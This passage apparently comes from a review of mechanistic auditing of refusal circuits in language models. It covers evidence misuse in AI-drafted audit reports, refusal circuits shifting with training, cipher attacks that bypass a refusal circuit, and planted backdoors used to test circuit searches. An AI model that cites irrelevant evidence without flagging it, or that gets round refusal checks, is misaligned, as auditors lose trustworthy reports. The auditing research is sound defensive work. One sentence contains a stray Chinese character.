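A sampled test of refusal is usually more useful than a certificate, because nobody can list every harmful request and no short rule defines when a model should refuse. An auditor who has a certificate should write that the result holds "on each of these 1,280 prompts" and attach the list.

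### Reports that cite the wrong evidence

A report can reach a correct conclusion while citing irrelevant evidence. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested this by having a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, write audit reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. Qwen reported on each passage under ten conditions, with the same instructions but different supporting evidence, for a total of 600 reports. Some of the evidence came from inside another model, Gemma 2 2B, such as labels for the features that the passage activated. In a control condition, Yoo took this internal evidence from a different passage without telling Qwen about the swap.

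Human reviewers scored the reports from four of the conditions on a scale of 1 to 5. Higher scores are better, except for misuse of evidence.

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts and notes from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
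| Internal evidence from another case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Of the 60 reports written with evidence from another case, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. Only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. Reports cited an average of 9.7 pieces of evidence when the evidence was irrelevant and 10.1 when it was relevant, so the number of citations is not a guide to quality.

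The conclusions were often right because the model could read the passage. Similarly, in a circuit audit, an auditor who already knows that a model refuses 96% of harmful requests could write a sensible conclusion and attach irrelevant ablation results. But the experiment used one small model as the auditor, and its subject was policy text, where the answer is in front of the reader. It doesn't show how often human experts would make the same mistake.

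Supplying both kinds of evidence gave the most useful reports, although this may be because the combined package was much larger, averaging 23 items instead of three. An audit team could borrow the control condition to test a language model before using it to draft findings. The team would给 the language model circuit results from a model other than the one being audited and check whether the draft reaches the same conclusion.

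Language models are also starting to write explanations of circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that stronger models usually propose well-grounded hypotheses but often fail to test them properly, because their plans are incomplete or their code has errors. It recommends rejecting plausible explanations that have not passed a causal test, and keeping failed experiments visible to human reviewers. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample of machine-written explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the automatic checks have flagged.

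Faulty code can reverse a conclusion without anyone noticing. *Auditing the Audit* identifies five such failures in audits of safety benchmarks, including changes to the test that silently had no effect. In a circuit audit, an ablation that never ran would leave refusals unchanged, making a necessary circuit look unnecessary. The auditor can catch this by recording an attention head's output before and after the ablation.

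### Requirements for audits, and for the studies they rely on

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, proposes eight requirements. Experts in a field such as medicine define the safety property. Technical auditors then locate and validate the relevant circuits, explain them in the field's own terms, and estimate how much the explanations cover. Finally, someone checks that any correction lasts and has no side effects. According to the paper, current methods fail two requirements: finding circuits automatically in large models, and translating explanations faithfully with measured coverage.

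Ablating the 24 heads in Example-8B reduced refusals by 247 out of 288, which gives a crude coverage figure of 86%. That figure describes the effect on the test requests, and is weak evidence of how much of the computation anyone understands. The translation matters most if the experts cannot check it. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) proposes a system that would let them question a model and order corrections without knowing how it works, so they would be unlikely to notice a bad translation.

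The studies an audit relies on may also need auditing. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) cites two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers post replications, failed attempts and criticisms, and gradually turn them into guidelines. The platform would also track what each claim depends on and warn a claim's followers if an assumption behind it turned out to be false.

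In an imaginary example, auditors review a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. They check the prompts, baselines and code, and reproduce the main result. Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of the word "urgent". When they instead measure the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "non urgent", several of the supposedly important components have little effect or a negative one, and the central claim fails.

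For example, suppose the model gives "urgent" and "non urgent" a probability of 30% each, and all other words a combined 40%. A patch that suppresses the other words might raise the first two to 45% each. The probability of "urgent" has risen by half, but it is still only as likely as "non urgent". A study of refusal could make the same mistake if it reports only the probability of "Sorry".

Lan and colleagues respond to five objections. One is that if a method controls the model, that is enough, and nobody needs a standard for explaining why it works. They reply that someone still has to define success. Their reply is convincing for refusal, because Liu and colleagues lowered the refusal margin sharply and still got very little harmful help from the model. Lan and colleagues also answer the objection that standards would stifle new ideas, saying that guidelines should be minimal and open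 to revision. Where a standard is hard to define, they would mark a result as uncertain instead of imposing an arbitrary threshold.

Others object that it is too early for standards, or that the field changes too quickly. Lan and colleagues answer that starting early will expose disagreements, and that general techniques such as activation patching will last. The second answer is only partly reassuring, because patching has lasted but advice on which metric and type of ablation to use has changed a good deal. Lan and colleagues also acknowledge that a checklist can make weak studies look rigorous. Their platform has no users yet, so an auditor cannot rely on it. For now, the auditor could apply their ten-step checklist for patching studies, which covers the prompts, the metric and the baselines, among other things.

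### When a finding expires

Further training can change how a model refuses. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three versions of each of three base models to refuse harmful requests. One version imitated example answers, another imitated answers that began with reasoning about safety, and the third learned to prefer good answers over bad ones. The researchers then patched the components that seemed most important. In the table, components that promote refusal have positive numbers, and those that suppress it have negative numbers.

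| Model | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head 25 in layer 30 has the largest effect (−0.33) | The MLP in layer 31 has the largest effect (+0.90) | Effects spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | All tested components promote refusal by similar amounts | Uneven, with the MLP in layer 39 at −0.44 | All tested components promote refusal by similar amounts |
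| Qwen3-8B | MLPs in the top layers promote refusal | The MLP in layer 31 suppresses refusal (−0.36) | The MLP in layer 32 promotes refusal (+0.48) |

A developer who located refusal in one of these versions could therefore be wrong about another version of the same base model. Counting refusals might not reveal the change. On one set of attacks, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers 4.3% of the time after training with reasoning, and 3.8% after training on preferences, although the circuits looked quite different. (On another set the gap was much larger, at 36.6% and 18.8%.)

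The study compares separately trained versions, so it doesn't measure how much a circuit changes when a developer updates an existing model. The *SafeEvo* searches described earlier suggest a more gradual change across successive stages of training. The preference versions were also trained on a different selection of data, which may account for part of the difference. Some rankings were also unstable when the researchers resampled the prompts for Gemma. The rank correlation was 0.93 for the version trained with reasoning, but 0.45 for plain imitation and 0.39 for preferences.

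Even an unchanged model can give different results. In two runs of the same Gemma version, with the same hardware and software, the responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance. An auditor should therefore repeat the original test a few times and record how much the results vary, because a changed circuit can't be distinguished from ordinary variation without that range.

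| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Any training, including a customer's fine-tuning | Ablation, isolation and random controls |
| The precision of the weights | The same tests |
| The system prompt | Refusal counts, and the circuit tests with the new prompt |
| The input or output filters | Refusal counts for the whole product |
| Opinion about the metric or method | The calculations, from stored answers and margins |
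| Nothing, but a new kind of attack has appeared | The tests, on prompts of that kind |

Retesting a known circuit takes little compute. With 300 harmful prompts, the auditor needs 2,400 answers to cover the intact model, the ablated model, the isolated circuit and five random sets. The auditor needs to search again only if the results fall outside the recorded range. The auditor should include some prompts that the developer has not seen.

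### Finding one route and ruling out others

A single well-controlled experiment can show that a mechanism exists, but to show that no other route leads to harmful behaviour, an auditor would have to rule out every alternative, including ones nobody has thought of. Seth and Sankarapu raised this difficulty about behavioural tests, and it applies to circuit tests too.

A refusal circuit can be real, necessary and specific while the model still gives harmful answers. Phi-4-mini, for example, refused harmful requests in plain text but not those written in Frank's cipher. Ablating the circuit would not have revealed this, because the enciphered requests did not activate it. A finding about the circuit should therefore never replace a finding about what the model will do.

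An auditor can still make a limited claim about absence by measuring how well the search works. Masiak and colleagues planted backdoors in known places by letting examples with the trigger change only certain units in each adapter module. When they used eight units per module, typically 98% of the circuit their search returned lay inside the planted set, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. With only one or two units per module, about 40% did. An auditor could train hidden routes to harmful behaviour into copies of a model and count how many the search finds.

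Suppose the search finds 18 of 20 planted routes, and the auditor had put the chance of a hidden route in the real model at 20%. If the search of the real model finds nothing, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 2.4\%$$

The 2.4% figure assumes that the search never raises a false alarm. In a signed finding, the auditor could write, "Our search found 18 of 20 planted routes, and found none in the deployed model." The 2.4% is less suitable because it depends on the auditor's initial guess. It also assumes that a real hidden route would be as easy to find as a planted one, which is doubtful if the route arose unintentionally in training or if someone deliberately concealed it.
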